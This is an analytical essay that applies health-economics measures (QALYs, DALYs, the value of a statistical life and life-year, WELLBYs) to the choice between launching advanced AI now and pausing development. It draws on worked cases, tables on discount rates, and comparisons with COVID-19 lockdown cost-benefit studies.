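A QALY calculation starts with a description of someone's health. The EQ-5D-5L, a widely used questionnaire, has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each question has five possible answers, so the questionnaire can describe 3,125 states of health.

Each state then needs a score. In a time trade-off interview, a researcher describes a state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An answer of seven years gives the state a score of 0.7. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative scores. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues) used 1,200 interviews with the British public about 102 states and fitted a statistical model to score the others. The new scores came out in March 2026. In *New EQ-5D-5L value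 set for the UK*, Walker expects them to inform decisions by NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England.

Suppose a patient would live for 10 years at a score of 0.6 without treatment, or 12 years at 0.8 with it. Treatment would raise the total from 6 QALYs to 9.6, a gain of 3.6. Health services often compare such gains with the cost of the treatment.

The standard gamble, another way to score a health state, is closer to the decision about AI. The researcher asks what risk of immediate death a person would accept for a cure. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 15% gives their present state a score of 0.85. If the average score is 0.85, the 40 years people have left are worth 34 QALYs. If launching AI gave everyone full health but no extra years, those 40 years would be worth 40 QALYs, so the highest tolerable risk of death from the launch would be 15%.

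Standard gambles usually produce higher scores than time trade-offs. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, mention one proposed explanation for this persistent difference, that people are not neutral about risks to their own survival. The higher scores mean that people accept less risk of death for a cure than their time trade-off answers imply, so time trade-off scores, including the new British ones, may make a risky launch look more acceptable than people would find it.

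Multiplying a score by a number of years also assumes that people would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health, however long they had left. Someone who would give up three years out of ten for full health would then give up 420 out of 1,400. That may be true, but nobody has faced such a choice.

### What full health is worth in the worked case

People today average about 0.85 on this scale. Turner and colleagues cite an English study that put life expectancy at 79.7 years for men and 83.3 for women, and quality-adjusted life expectancy at 68.2 for both. That makes the average year worth 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women. The World Health Organization's global figures, 62.8 healthy years out of 73.3, also give 0.86, although they use DALY weights, which measure something slightly different.

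A QALY score cannot go above 1, so a launch could raise the average year from 0.85 to at most 1, a gain of 18%. Curing every physical disease would not be enough to achieve this, because many people would still be below full health due to anxiety or depression, which the new British scores weight more heavily than the older ones did.

Bostrom allows for much larger gains. He gives life before the launch a quality weight q₀ and life afterwards a weight q₁, and his tables set q₁ at two or ten times q₀. He calls the results quality-adjusted life-years, but they cannot be QALYs in the usual sense. The health scale stops at 1, so for life after the launch to be twice as good, the average person today could score no more than 0.5, and for it to be ten times as good, no more than 0.1. His weights make more sense as guesses about how much better life would be overall, including wealth, freedom and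 other things a superintelligence might provide.

The choice between these scales settles the worked case at a 3% discount rate:

| Life after a successful launch | Launching now | Launching after ten years at 5% risk | Launching after ten years at no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than now | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.4 |
| Full health, up from 0.85 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Twice as good as now | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
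| Ten times as good as now | 293.0 | 218.4 | 229.5 |

(The second row counts years of full health and the others count years at today's quality, so the figures are comparable only within a row.)

If life becomes twice as good, launching now is far better than pausing for ten years, and no reduction in risk could justify the pause. Even a perfectly safe launch in year ten would give only 52.5 quality-adjusted years, because everyone would have lost a decade of the better life.

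The ordinary QALY gain is also just enough to rule out the pause. With full health after the launch, a perfectly safe launch in year ten gives 29.2 QALYs, against 29.3 for launching now. This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If average health today were 0.87 instead of 0.85, a pause that removed nearly all the risk would be worthwhile. Such a pause would also be worthwhile if deaths fell immediately after either launch but full health took ten years to arrive, because the break-even cut in risk would then be about 9.3 points. The five-point cut in the worked case is clearly too small to justify a pause under the QALY calculation.

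Health improvements affect the verdict less if AI medicine extends life only modestly. Suppose success gives everyone full health and 20 extra years, with no discounting. Launching now gives 54.0 QALYs and pausing gives 54.5, so pausing is still better, though the break-even cut rises from 1.1 points to 4.0.

Turner and colleagues warn against scoring every year added by a treatment as a year of full health. This exaggerates the benefit, because health normally declines with age. The worked case assumes that AI medicine could provide 1,400 years of full health. If AI kept people alive but left their average health at 0.85, the tie at 3% would return.

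### Why discounting now favours launching

When life after the launch is no better than life now, discounting helps the pause. Once there is a noticeable gain in quality, it does the opposite:

| Discount rate | Break-even cut with no gain in quality | Break-even cut with health rising from 0.85 to 1 | Break-even cut with life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 points | 7.5 points | 7.8 points |
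| 1.5% | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | Above 10 points |
| 3% | 5.0 points | Above 10 points | Above 10 points |
| 5% | 2.8 points | Above 10 points | Above 10 points |

Discounting gives more weight to the first ten years, so it favours whichever option makes those years better. If quality of life is the same before and after a launch, that option is the pause, which gives the average person 9.6 years of life in the decade, against about 9.0 for launching now. But if quality of life is 0.85 before a launch and people are in full health after it, the pause gives 8.1 QALYs in the decade and launching now still gives 9.0. The two options give equal QALYs over the decade when health today is about 93% as good as health after the launch.

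Bostrom expects this reversal when the quality gap is "sufficiently large", but with a mortality hazard of 0.83% and a ten-year pause, an ordinary improvement in health is large enough.

This makes choosing a discount rate more awkward for anyone using QALYs. According to Turner and colleagues, the World Health Organization asked analysts in its 2021 guidance to present results with health both undiscounted and discounted at 3%. In the worked case, a ten-year pause is acceptable under one of these calculations if it removes 7.5 points of risk, but is ruled out completely under the other.

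### How much quality can shorten a pause

A ten-year pause may be too long when a shorter one would be worthwhile. Bostrom's rule for choosing a launch date extends easily to quality. Let C be the discounted, quality-adjusted value of life after a success, which is q₁ / (m₁ + ρ). As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, r is the rate of safety progress and ρ is the discount rate. The world should launch when the catastrophe risk falls to

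p = (m₀ + ρ − q₀/C) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

A better life after the launch makes C larger and q₀/C smaller, so people should accept more risk. But q₀/C can't fall below zero, which limits how much risk they should accept. With Bostrom's death rate, a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the limit is 34%. At any higher risk, waiting is better no matter how good life after the launch would be, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

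These are the best delays for a starting risk of 20% on the same assumptions, with Bostrom's death rate and with the one in the worked case:

| Life after a successful launch | Best delay with a 2.5% hazard | Best delay with a 0.83% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No better than now | 2.6 years | 12.6 years |
| Full health, up from 0.85 | 1.0 year | 8.1 years |
| Twice as good as now | None | 2.1 years |
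| Ten times as good as now | None | None |

At the more realistic death rate, replacing a true QALY gain with Bostrom's doubling cuts the best delay from about eight years to two. If the starting risk is 10%, as in the worked case, a true QALY gain supports a delay of about 1.6 years. An analyst who labels a calculation "QALYs" but uses a doubling is therefore making a large assumption that readers could easily miss.

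### DALYs and the standard lifespan

The World Bank introduced DALYs in 1993 to measure how much healthy life the world loses to each disease. For illness, the calculation multiplies the time someone lives with a condition by a disability weight, where 0 is perfect health and 1 is as bad as being dead. For death, it adds the years the person had left according to a standard life table. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies at 65 accounts for 2 DALYs from illness and 25.7 from death.

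The standard life table describes an unusually long-lived population. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* uses the 2010 version, which takes the lowest death rate observed at each age in any country of more than five million people and gives a life expectancy at birth of 86 years. In the more recent version used by *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a 15-year-old can expect to live another 74 years. Actual global life expectancy in 2023 was 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, according to KSL's *Global life expectancy back to pre-pandemic levels*. Researchers use one high standard for everyone because local life tables would make a death in a poor country count for less than a death at the same age in a rich one.

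That is a sensible way to compare countries, but it leaves out most of what a successful launch might offer. Somebody who dies at 65 during the pause may miss 1,400 years of life, but the table counts only 25.7 of them. DALYs also can't capture a general improvement in life. Since 2010, researchers have based the disability weights on surveys in which people read descriptions of two individuals and choose the healthier one, so greater wealth or freedom doesn't count.

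*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. Illness among the living probably accounts for about a billion of those, assuming the average person loses about 12% of a year to it. The other 1.8 billion, divided among roughly 62 million deaths, is about 29 years per death, which we can round to 30. More years would be lost per death in a catastrophe, because it would kill people of all ages. The average person alive today is in their early thirties and has about 56 years left on the standard life table.

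With no discounting, launching now results in 5.6 DALYs per person, which is 10% of 56. Pausing is better because it results in 4.7, with 2.5 from ordinary deaths and 2.2 from the launch in year ten, when the survivors would have about 48 standard years left. The pause breaks even if it cuts the risk by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for plain life-years.

Those figures leave out illness. If a successful launch would end all illness, the pause adds another 1.1 DALYs per person, for a total of 5.8 against 5.6, and the break-even cut rises to 5.5 points. This slight advantage for launching now disappears if we include the occasional deaths of young people after a successful launch. Measured in DALYs, the pause is better if AI mainly prevents deaths, and about as good as launching now if AI also ends illness.

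DALYs give absurd results when totaled over a whole 1,400-year life. A person who lived that long with a minor condition weighted at 0.05 would accumulate 70 DALYs, more than the 56 that an average person would lose by dying today. This happens because every year of illness counts as a loss, but years beyond the standard lifespan don't count as a gain.

A successful launch would also change the life table. Turner and colleagues explain that the current standard uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded at each age in any country. If AI medicine gave one country 1,400-year lives, the standard would eventually rise to match, and a death would count as many times more DALYs. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the disability weights and replacing the standard lifespan with a forecast of how long people would live. Economic evaluations often make a similar substitution by using local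 life expectancy. With 1,400 years in the table, the DALY result would be close to the undiscounted QALY result and would favor launching now.

The disease figures also suggest ways to make a pause less harmful. The GBD collaborators attribute nearly half of all DALYs to 88 risk factors that people can change, including high blood pressure, air pollution and smoking. If better public health raised average health during the pause from 0.85 to 0.9, the QALY break-even cut at a 3% discount rate would fall to 8.7 points, and it would fall further if fewer people died.

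### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives?

If a disabled person's health scores 0.5, extending their life by 20 years produces 10 QALYs, while doing the same for someone in full health produces 20. Disability groups have long objected that a health service using QALYs will therefore put less effort into keeping disabled people alive. Turner and colleagues accept that this is a real ethical concern and say it applies to DALYs too.

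In the worked case, at a 3% discount rate, a person in full health is indifferent between launching now and pausing. For someone who scores 0.5 and would be cured by a successful launch, launching now gives 29.3 and pausing gives 25.2. Disabled people appear to have a strong interest in an early launch because the calculation treats the life they would risk as only half as valuable. Many of them would reject that description of their lives, and it would be wrong to cite their supposed interests as a reason to hurry without asking them.

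The common objection that QALYs give too little weight to saving disabled people has less force here, because someone who dies during the pause loses the years after the launch, and those years count fully if AI medicine would have restored their health. The objection still applies to people with conditions that AI couldn't cure, or that they don't regard as needing a cure. A person who scored 0.5 for 1,400 years would have 700 QALYs to lose, half as many as someone in full health.

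One alternative, the equal value of life-years, gives every added year of life the same weight, whoever lives it, and still counts health improvements in years people would have lived anyway. This would correct the half-weight given to people whom AI couldn't cure. In the worked case, the break-even cut stays at about 10 points with a 3% discount rate, because most of the result comes from everyone's health during the pause, which this alternative still adjusts for quality.

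Defenders of the QALY point out that a measure that ignored quality of life would also treat disabled people badly, because a drug that relieved severe pain without lengthening life would score nothing. Turner and colleagues add that health services would still have to choose between patients without QALYs, and that an explicit calculation may leave less room for political pressure. They also note that decision-makers can consider fairness alongside the QALY total. These are good replies to the proposal that health services should stop measuring quality altogether, but they are weaker as a defence of basing a decision on the total alone. A global decision about AI would also have no appeals process for people who thought the scores misrepresented them.

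### Legal limits in the United States

American law already restricts QALYs. The 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, from using them to ration care. In February 2024, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to extend the ban to all federally funded health programmes, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’ in federal health programs*. A supporter told Congress that nearly 200 advocacy groups wanted a ban, and cited a 2019 report by the National Council on Disability that condemned QALYs.

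The Biden administration said it opposed the bill partly because it would have taken funds from a public health programme created by the Affordable Care Act (Axios, 2024). The bill also banned "similar measures", and Managed Healthcare Executive's *House Passes QALY Ban Bill* (2024) described some experts' fears that this could discourage any comparison of how well treatments work.

The bill did not become law. Its supporters tried again with the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, which the Down syndrome organisation NDSS backs. The bill-tracking site OurCongress still listed the new bill as in committee in May 2026.

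Both bills concern coverage and payment in federal health programmes, so neither would stop an agency from using QALYs to study a pause in AI development. But federal health programmes may not be allowed to use QALYs, so an American agency that uses them to study a pause should probably publish unadjusted life-years as well.

### Patients' valuations and the public's

The people who score health states in interviews have usually not lived in them. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of people who become paraplegic. The change is terrible at first, but its effect on their experience often lessens as they adapt and pay attention to other parts of their lives, which outsiders tend not to expect.

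Many agencies compromise by asking patients to describe their health and the public to score the descriptions. The case for using the public's scores is that everyone pays for the health service and anyone may need it. Patients might also understate their losses if they have adapted by giving up things they valued. The case for using patients' scores is that patients know what the condition is like.

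Patients' scores can be much higher. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That implies a score of at least 0.92. The people responsible for deciding on their behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time, and patients still alive a year later had become more reluctant.

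Using 0.92 for everyone's present health would lower the break-even cut in the worked case at 3% from just above 10 points to 8.0. The five-point cut would still be too small, but a much safer launch in year ten could now justify the wait. These patients don't represent the world's population, so 0.92 is only an illustration, but it shows that the case for hurrying depends partly on rating illness as worse than many ill people do.

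Kahneman's point is also a reason to be careful when estimating how good life would be after the launch. Nobody has lived in a world with superintelligence, so anyone who rates life in one is like a healthy person imagining paraplegia. If people adapt to extraordinary wealth as they adapt to disability, a life that looks twice as good to us now might feel only slightly better to the people living it.

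### Measuring wellbeing instead of health

A measure that covers more than health could in principle include the benefits Bostrom has in mind. One wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, is usually one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. Because people rate their lives as a whole, their answers can reflect loneliness, work and money as well as illness. Turner and colleagues also mention measures of capabilities (what people are free to do and be), which may suit social care better than health scores.

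The WELLBY also has a maximum, since no one can rate their life above 10. Suppose the average person rates their life at 5.5. If a score of 0 is as bad as being dead, raising everyone to 10 would make life about 1.8 times as good. But people may regard a life at 2 as no better than being dead. The average life is then worth 3.5 points and the best possible life 8, or about 2.3 times as much. Bostrom's doubling is therefore possible on a wellbeing scale, but it requires nearly everyone to be almost completely satisfied. A tenfold improvement is possible only if a life at 5 is no better than being dead, which would make the average life today barely worth living.

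The scale may be too short, because a superintelligence might make lives far better than anything people now imagine when they answer 10. If so, surveys can't measure how large the gain would be. Analysts who use a tenfold gain should present it as their own assumption.

A wellbeing measure can also count against launching. Bostrom's tables consider only cases where life after a successful launch is at least as good as life today. People could survive the launch and still be less satisfied, for instance if they lost work that mattered to them or had little say in how AI systems ran the world. If life after the launch were 10% worse than today, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile at a 3% discount rate as long as it cut the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points.

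## Putting money values on lives

The metrics so far compare only deaths or life-years. Deciding how much income to give up for a safer launch requires putting lives and income in the same unit, and government economists use money. They can apply a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is usually the same for every death, or a value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which is the same for every year of life. Leaving income aside, a single VSL ranks the options exactly as a count of deaths does, so in the worked case it favours launching now. A VSLY can reverse that ranking, because most of the people who die during a pause are old.

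### Where the numbers come from

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, uses an example to derive the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, and that amount is the VSL. The example doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

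American agencies mostly infer these amounts from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The results vary a lot. For 2026, the US health department (HHS) uses a central VSL of $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), last updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million. The $10 million used in many papers on AI risk is therefore a little out of date.

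HHS calculates its VSLY by dividing the VSL by the discounted years of life that a typical person in the wage studies has left. That person is 40 and can expect to live another 40.7 years, or 23.1 years when discounted at 3% a year. Dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives a VSLY of about $611,000. At a 7% discount rate, the person has only 13.7 discounted years left, so the VSLY rises to $1.03 million. HHS also calculates a value per QALY. The person has 19.5 QALYs left at the 3% rate, so each is worth $726,000.

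This method assumes that a year of life is worth the same to everyone, however many years they have left. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, say that neither theory nor evidence supports this assumption. Analysts use the method because it is easy to apply and fits the intuition that a death at 85 is a smaller loss than a death at 25.

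### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones used a VSL in his 2025 paper to ask how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A $10 million VSL values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But the money would protect all of someone's remaining years, so they could reasonably spread the cost over a decade or two.

His model is more careful than this. People choose how much of their income to spend on safety each year for ten years, and then face the risk once. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if they spend nothing. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A rough approximation suggests spending 40% of GDP each year. The full solution is lower, at 15.8%, because each extra dollar hurts more to give up and buys less safety than the one before.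 Spending that much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations count a little | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives future people any weight. It includes as many future people as are alive today and values each whole life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. That triples the stakes, but it still leaves out nearly everyone who would count under the total view.

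Nobody knows how much safety the money would buy, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Counting the same limited number of future people raised the average to 18.4%. Jones told Gilson in 2026 that his results supported spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

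Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with the arithmetic regulators use. They expect a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

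At a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years, it is still worth $646 billion at a 7% annual discount rate. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if no one born later is counted. With the inputs they think more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

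The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, which they defend by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. That seems plausible for the package as a whole, but much of its cost is for pandemic defence, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so their calculation is little help in estimating how much AI risk a given sum would remove.

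Both papers consider spending money on safety while technology advances at its usual pace. They don't make a case for a pause, and they leave out the people who would die waiting for AI medicine. In the worked case, with a VSL of $10 million, the reduction in expected deaths from catastrophe is worth about $540,000 a person, but the deaths during the ten-year wait cost about $830,000. A government could therefore accept everything in Jones and still reject the pause. If it could achieve the same five-point cut in catastrophe risk without delay, it should be willing to pay up to $500,000 a person, or nearly six years of American GDP.

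Shulman and Thornley see a limit to what cost-benefit analysis can justify. They think some policies would burden people alive today too heavily, such as paying researchers to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks, and they note that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. A pause that removed five percentage points of risk would be much more worthwhile than these policies, but it would impose the same kind of burden.

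### What lockdown studies show

The closest precedent for putting a money value on a pause is the research on COVID-19 lockdowns. Governments accepted a large economic loss to reduce a risk of death, and economists then tried to work out whether the lockdowns had been worth it. Most of the people governments were trying to save were old, so the answer often depended on how an analyst valued an old person's life.

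Robinson and colleagues compared three ways of valuing deaths at different ages, all starting from a VSL of $10.63 million at age 40. The first gives everyone that value. The second uses a constant VSLY, so a death at 85 or over is valued at $2.03 million and a baby's at $13.88 million. The third follows the pattern in many wage studies, where the VSL rises until middle age and then falls. Weighted by the ages of Americans who had died of COVID-19 up to May 2020, the average death was valued at $10.63 million under the first method, $4.47 million under the second and $8.31 million under the third.

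They then applied these values to a study by Thunström and colleagues, in which social distancing saved 1.24 million lives at a cost of $7.2 trillion. Distancing is worth its cost if each life saved is worth more than about $5.8 million.

| Way of valuing a life | Benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same VSL for everyone | $13.16 trillion | $7.2 trillion | Yes |
| VSL that peaks in middle age | $10.30 trillion | $7.2 trillion | Yes |
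| Constant VSLY | $5.54 trillion | $7.2 trillion | No |

The result in the middle row is uncertain because it depends on two of the authors' choices. The wage data stop at age 62, so they assumed that the value stays at $8.15 million after that. They also preferred the version of the curve that adjusts for people's year of birth, because earnings differ between generations. The other version gives an average of only $4.18 million, and with it the policy would fail the cost-benefit test. In a second study, where a lockdown saved many more lives for less money, the benefits far exceeded the costs under every method.

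Economists who judged lockdowns by what a health service will pay for a QALY were much more critical. David Miles did this for Britain in a 2020 column for VoxEU. He supposed that the lockdown had saved 440,000 people and given each of them ten more years in full health, and he valued each year at £30,000, the most that the National Health Service would normally pay. The benefit came to £132 billion, against at least £200 billion in lost output. He thought 440,000 was far too high and that the true balance was therefore worse.

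On those favourable assumptions, the lockdown would have been justified if a QALY were worth more than about £45,000. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* (Iwamoto, 2021) compares the study behind the column with one by Rowthorn and Maciejowski, who valued each life at £2 million instead of £300,000. At £2 million each, Miles's figure of 440,000 lives would be worth £880 billion. In the British and American studies Iwamoto reviewed, estimates of the cost of saving a life mostly varied much less than the values economists placed on a life.

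The value of a life also affects how long a restriction should last. *Economic evaluation of strategies against coronavirus*, a systematic review, reports that Rowthorn and Maciejowski found a ten-week lockdown optimal only if each victim's life was worth more than £10 million. A short lockdown can be worthwhile at a much lower value, because the first weeks save more lives than the later ones. Similarly, if the safety gains from pausing AI development come early, a short pause can be worthwhile at a lower value of life than a long one.

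In Australia, Martin Lally judged lockdowns against a health-service benchmark of roughly A$100,000 per QALY and found them far too expensive. *Are We Better-Off?*, another Australian study, reports his estimate that the people who died in the first waves would otherwise have lived only about five more years, because many were in nursing homes. The study considers 10 to 12 years more appropriate once the virus was spreading through the whole population.

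Another Australian study, *What vaccination rate(s) minimize total societal costs after 'opening up' to COVID-19?*, uses a VSL of A$5 million for people under 60, falling steadily to A$500,000 by age 89, and a VSLY of A$217,000. At that VSLY, without discounting, the average death would be valued at about A$1.1 million using Lally's estimate of the years lost and A$2.4 million using the longer estimate. With Lally's benchmark, it would be valued at about A$500,000.

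The two approaches can give very different values for the same benefit. The American study *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* estimates that the response to the first wave prevented between 940,000 and 1.04 million deaths. Preventing those deaths was worth between $285 billion and $530 billion at $50,000 per QALY, a common benchmark in American research. At the VSL of $10.63 million, it would be worth at least $10 trillion.

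### The dispute over older people's lives

Few government agencies are willing to put a lower value on old people's lives, partly because the EPA met with protests when it tried. In 2002 and 2003, the agency's analyses of the Bush administration's Clear Skies proposal on air pollution included an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Older people's organisations and environmental groups protested against what opponents called the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using it.

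The EPA now recommends using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone, regardless of age or income. Robinson and colleagues think the public opposes age adjustments partly because people mistake the VSL for the government's valuation of a person, when it is meant to reflect what people would pay for a little more safety for themselves. Economists do calculate it that way, but a government that spends less on protecting some people because their lives are assigned a lower value is still treating them differently.

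Raising the value for some ages has been controversial too. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice as much as adults'. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew it in February, saying that the evidence was weak, that the guidance was inconsistent with other agencies, and that it appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation.

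A 37% discount for people over 70 would not be enough to justify the pause in the worked case. If deaths follow the American age pattern, the discount would lower the risk reduction needed to break even from 8.1 percentage points to about 6. Using a constant value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is a much bigger adjustment, because an 85-year-old then counts for less than a fifth as much as a 40-year-old.

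### What age adjustment does to a pause

Deaths during a pause would be almost as concentrated among the old as deaths from COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, 81% of Americans who died of COVID-19 were 65 or over, compared with 75% of those who died of any cause. A lockdown burdens everyone to protect the old, whereas a pause leads to more deaths among the old in order to protect everyone. Valuing old people's lives less therefore weakens the case for a lockdown but strengthens the case for a pause.

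The next table applies the three methods to the worked case, using the age-specific values from Robinson and colleagues and American age data. Deaths in a catastrophe have the same age distribution as the whole population, while deaths during the pause have the age distribution of ordinary American deaths.

| Way of valuing a life | Average ordinary death | Average death in an immediate catastrophe | Break-even risk cut, no discounting | Break-even risk cut, later deaths discounted at 3% |
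|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same VSL for everyone | $10.6 million | $10.6 million | 8.1 points | 5.9 points |
| VSL that peaks in middle age | $8.3 million | $8.0 million | 8.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Constant VSLY, ordinary lifespans | $4.9 million | $10.0 million | 2.9 points | None needed |

With a constant value of a statistical life year (VSLY), an ordinary death counts for about half as much as a death in a catastrophe, and the five-point cut in risk easily justifies the pause. If the analyst also discounts later deaths, the pause is worthwhile even if the risk doesn't fall at all, because a catastrophe in ten years then counts as less bad than one now, and the deaths in between count for little.

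The VSL that peaks in middle age has the opposite effect. It values everyone under 25 at $5.4 million, less than an 80-year-old. Relying on this low value is odd, because Robinson and colleagues note that studies often find higher values for children than for adults. Without discounting, giving everyone under 25 the same value as a 40-year-old would lower the break-even cut to about 6.9 points, which is still too high to justify the pause.

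The VSLY result also assumes that the people who die during the pause would otherwise have lived to an ordinary age. If AI medicine after a successful launch would have given them 1,400 years, each of them loses about 33 discounted years at a 3% rate. At HHS's $611,000 a year, each death then costs about $20 million, whether the person is 25 or 85. With ordinary lifespans, the death of someone over 85 would cost about $2.7 million at the same VSLY, less than a seventh as much. Under the longer lifespans, the comparison multiplies the count of discounted life-years by a fixed dollar value, and the five-point cut only just breaks even.

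So an analyst can't settle the question of age by choosing between a VSL and a VSLY. Someone who says a pause would mostly deprive old people of their last few years is assuming that AI would not have extended their lives by much.

### Rising incomes

HHS assumes that the VSL grows in line with real earnings, at about 1.1% a year, which takes it from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035 and partly offsets discounting. HHS publishes values for discount rates of 3% and 7%, and with one VSL for everyone, the choice between them reverses the verdict:

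| Discount rate | Break-even cut if the VSL stays the same | Break-even cut if the VSL grows 1.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 7% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

An agency that followed ordinary practice and reported results at both discount rates would find the pause unjustified at one and clearly justified at the other. The 7% rate is hard to defend here because it was meant to reflect the return on private investment, and no one could reduce the loss from a death in year ten by saving more.

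A launch might also make people much richer. If incomes rose tenfold and the VSL rose in proportion, a life would be valued at $141 million afterwards. An analyst who let the VSL change this way could count the same person's death as ten times worse on one path than on the other. Using today's incomes for both paths avoids this.

Incomes also differ between countries. If the VSL is proportional to income, it is $1.4 million in a country a tenth as rich as the United States. American agencies don't make this adjustment between richer and poorer Americans, and there is no obvious reason to make it between nations in a global analysis. But applying the American figure to everyone gives totals that the world could not pay. At $14.1 million each, the 236 million extra deaths from the pause in the worked case would count as a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, roughly 30 years of world output.

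### From small risks to the death of everyone

The EPA says that its regulations typically lower a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. In the worked case, delaying the launch lowers the risk by 50 times that. Robinson and colleagues point out that someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk would struggle to pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk, and that most people could not pay $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk. Jones starts from this last figure. His full model accounts for people's limited ability to pay by making each extra dollar of spending harder to bear, but simply multiplying the VSL by the risk does not.

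Iwamoto argues that, for this reason, values based on very small risks probably overstated the benefits of lockdowns. They could also overstate the benefits of a pause, though they would overstate its costs in lives as well. People over 80 face a far larger risk of dying in the next ten years than any risk in a wage study, and they could not pay the price the VSL implies to remove it either.

Being unable to pay to avoid a risk is also weak evidence of how bad the risk is. At a VSL of $14.1 million, cutting the risk of death by five percentage points is worth $705,000 a person, and few people have that much money. But many would refuse $705,000 from a company to accept a five-point increase in their risk of dying. Wealth limits how much people can pay for safety, but not how much they would demand to give it up. The amount they would demand is the appropriate measure if people are entitled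 to be free of the risk from AI, and the amount they would pay is appropriate if they have to buy their safety from its developers. The entitlement seems much more reasonable for a risk that a few companies impose on everyone else.

The VSL also comes from risks that leave the rest of the world intact. A construction worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects their children to outlive them, which extinction would rule out. Standard cost-benefit analysis usually counts only what people would pay for their own safety, so it leaves out their concern for their children and later generations. To include part of this concern, Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could find out what people would pay for projects that mainly help humanity's long-term prospects, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, and fund those projects up to that amount.

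People may also pay more to avoid some kinds of death than others. Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that the VSL could be up to twice as high for risks that people dread, don't understand or can't control. An AI catastrophe fits that description well. Doubling the VSL for deaths from AI would justify the pause even if the VSL were otherwise uniform, since the benefits exceed the costs once each death from AI counts for about one and a half ordinary deaths. But many of those who die during a pause would have cancer, and British and American officials have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer too. To justify the pause, the premium would have to be larger for AI than for the diseases that AI might cure.

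Some agencies respond to uncertain values by leaving them out. The EPA announced in January 2026 that it would no longer put money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, saying the estimates were too uncertain, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). In a comparison of costs and benefits, this has the same effect as valuing them at zero. An agency that did the same with catastrophe risk would count the cost of delay but not the benefit of reducing that risk, so it would reject every pause.

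### What a health service's threshold measures

The £30,000 in the British calculation is roughly the most the health service should pay for a QALY when its budget is fixed. If it pays more than that for one treatment, it has to give up other treatments that would have done more good. A VSL measures how much of their own consumption people would give up to be safer. Both numbers can be right, because a government may give its health service less money than people would be willing to pay for better health.

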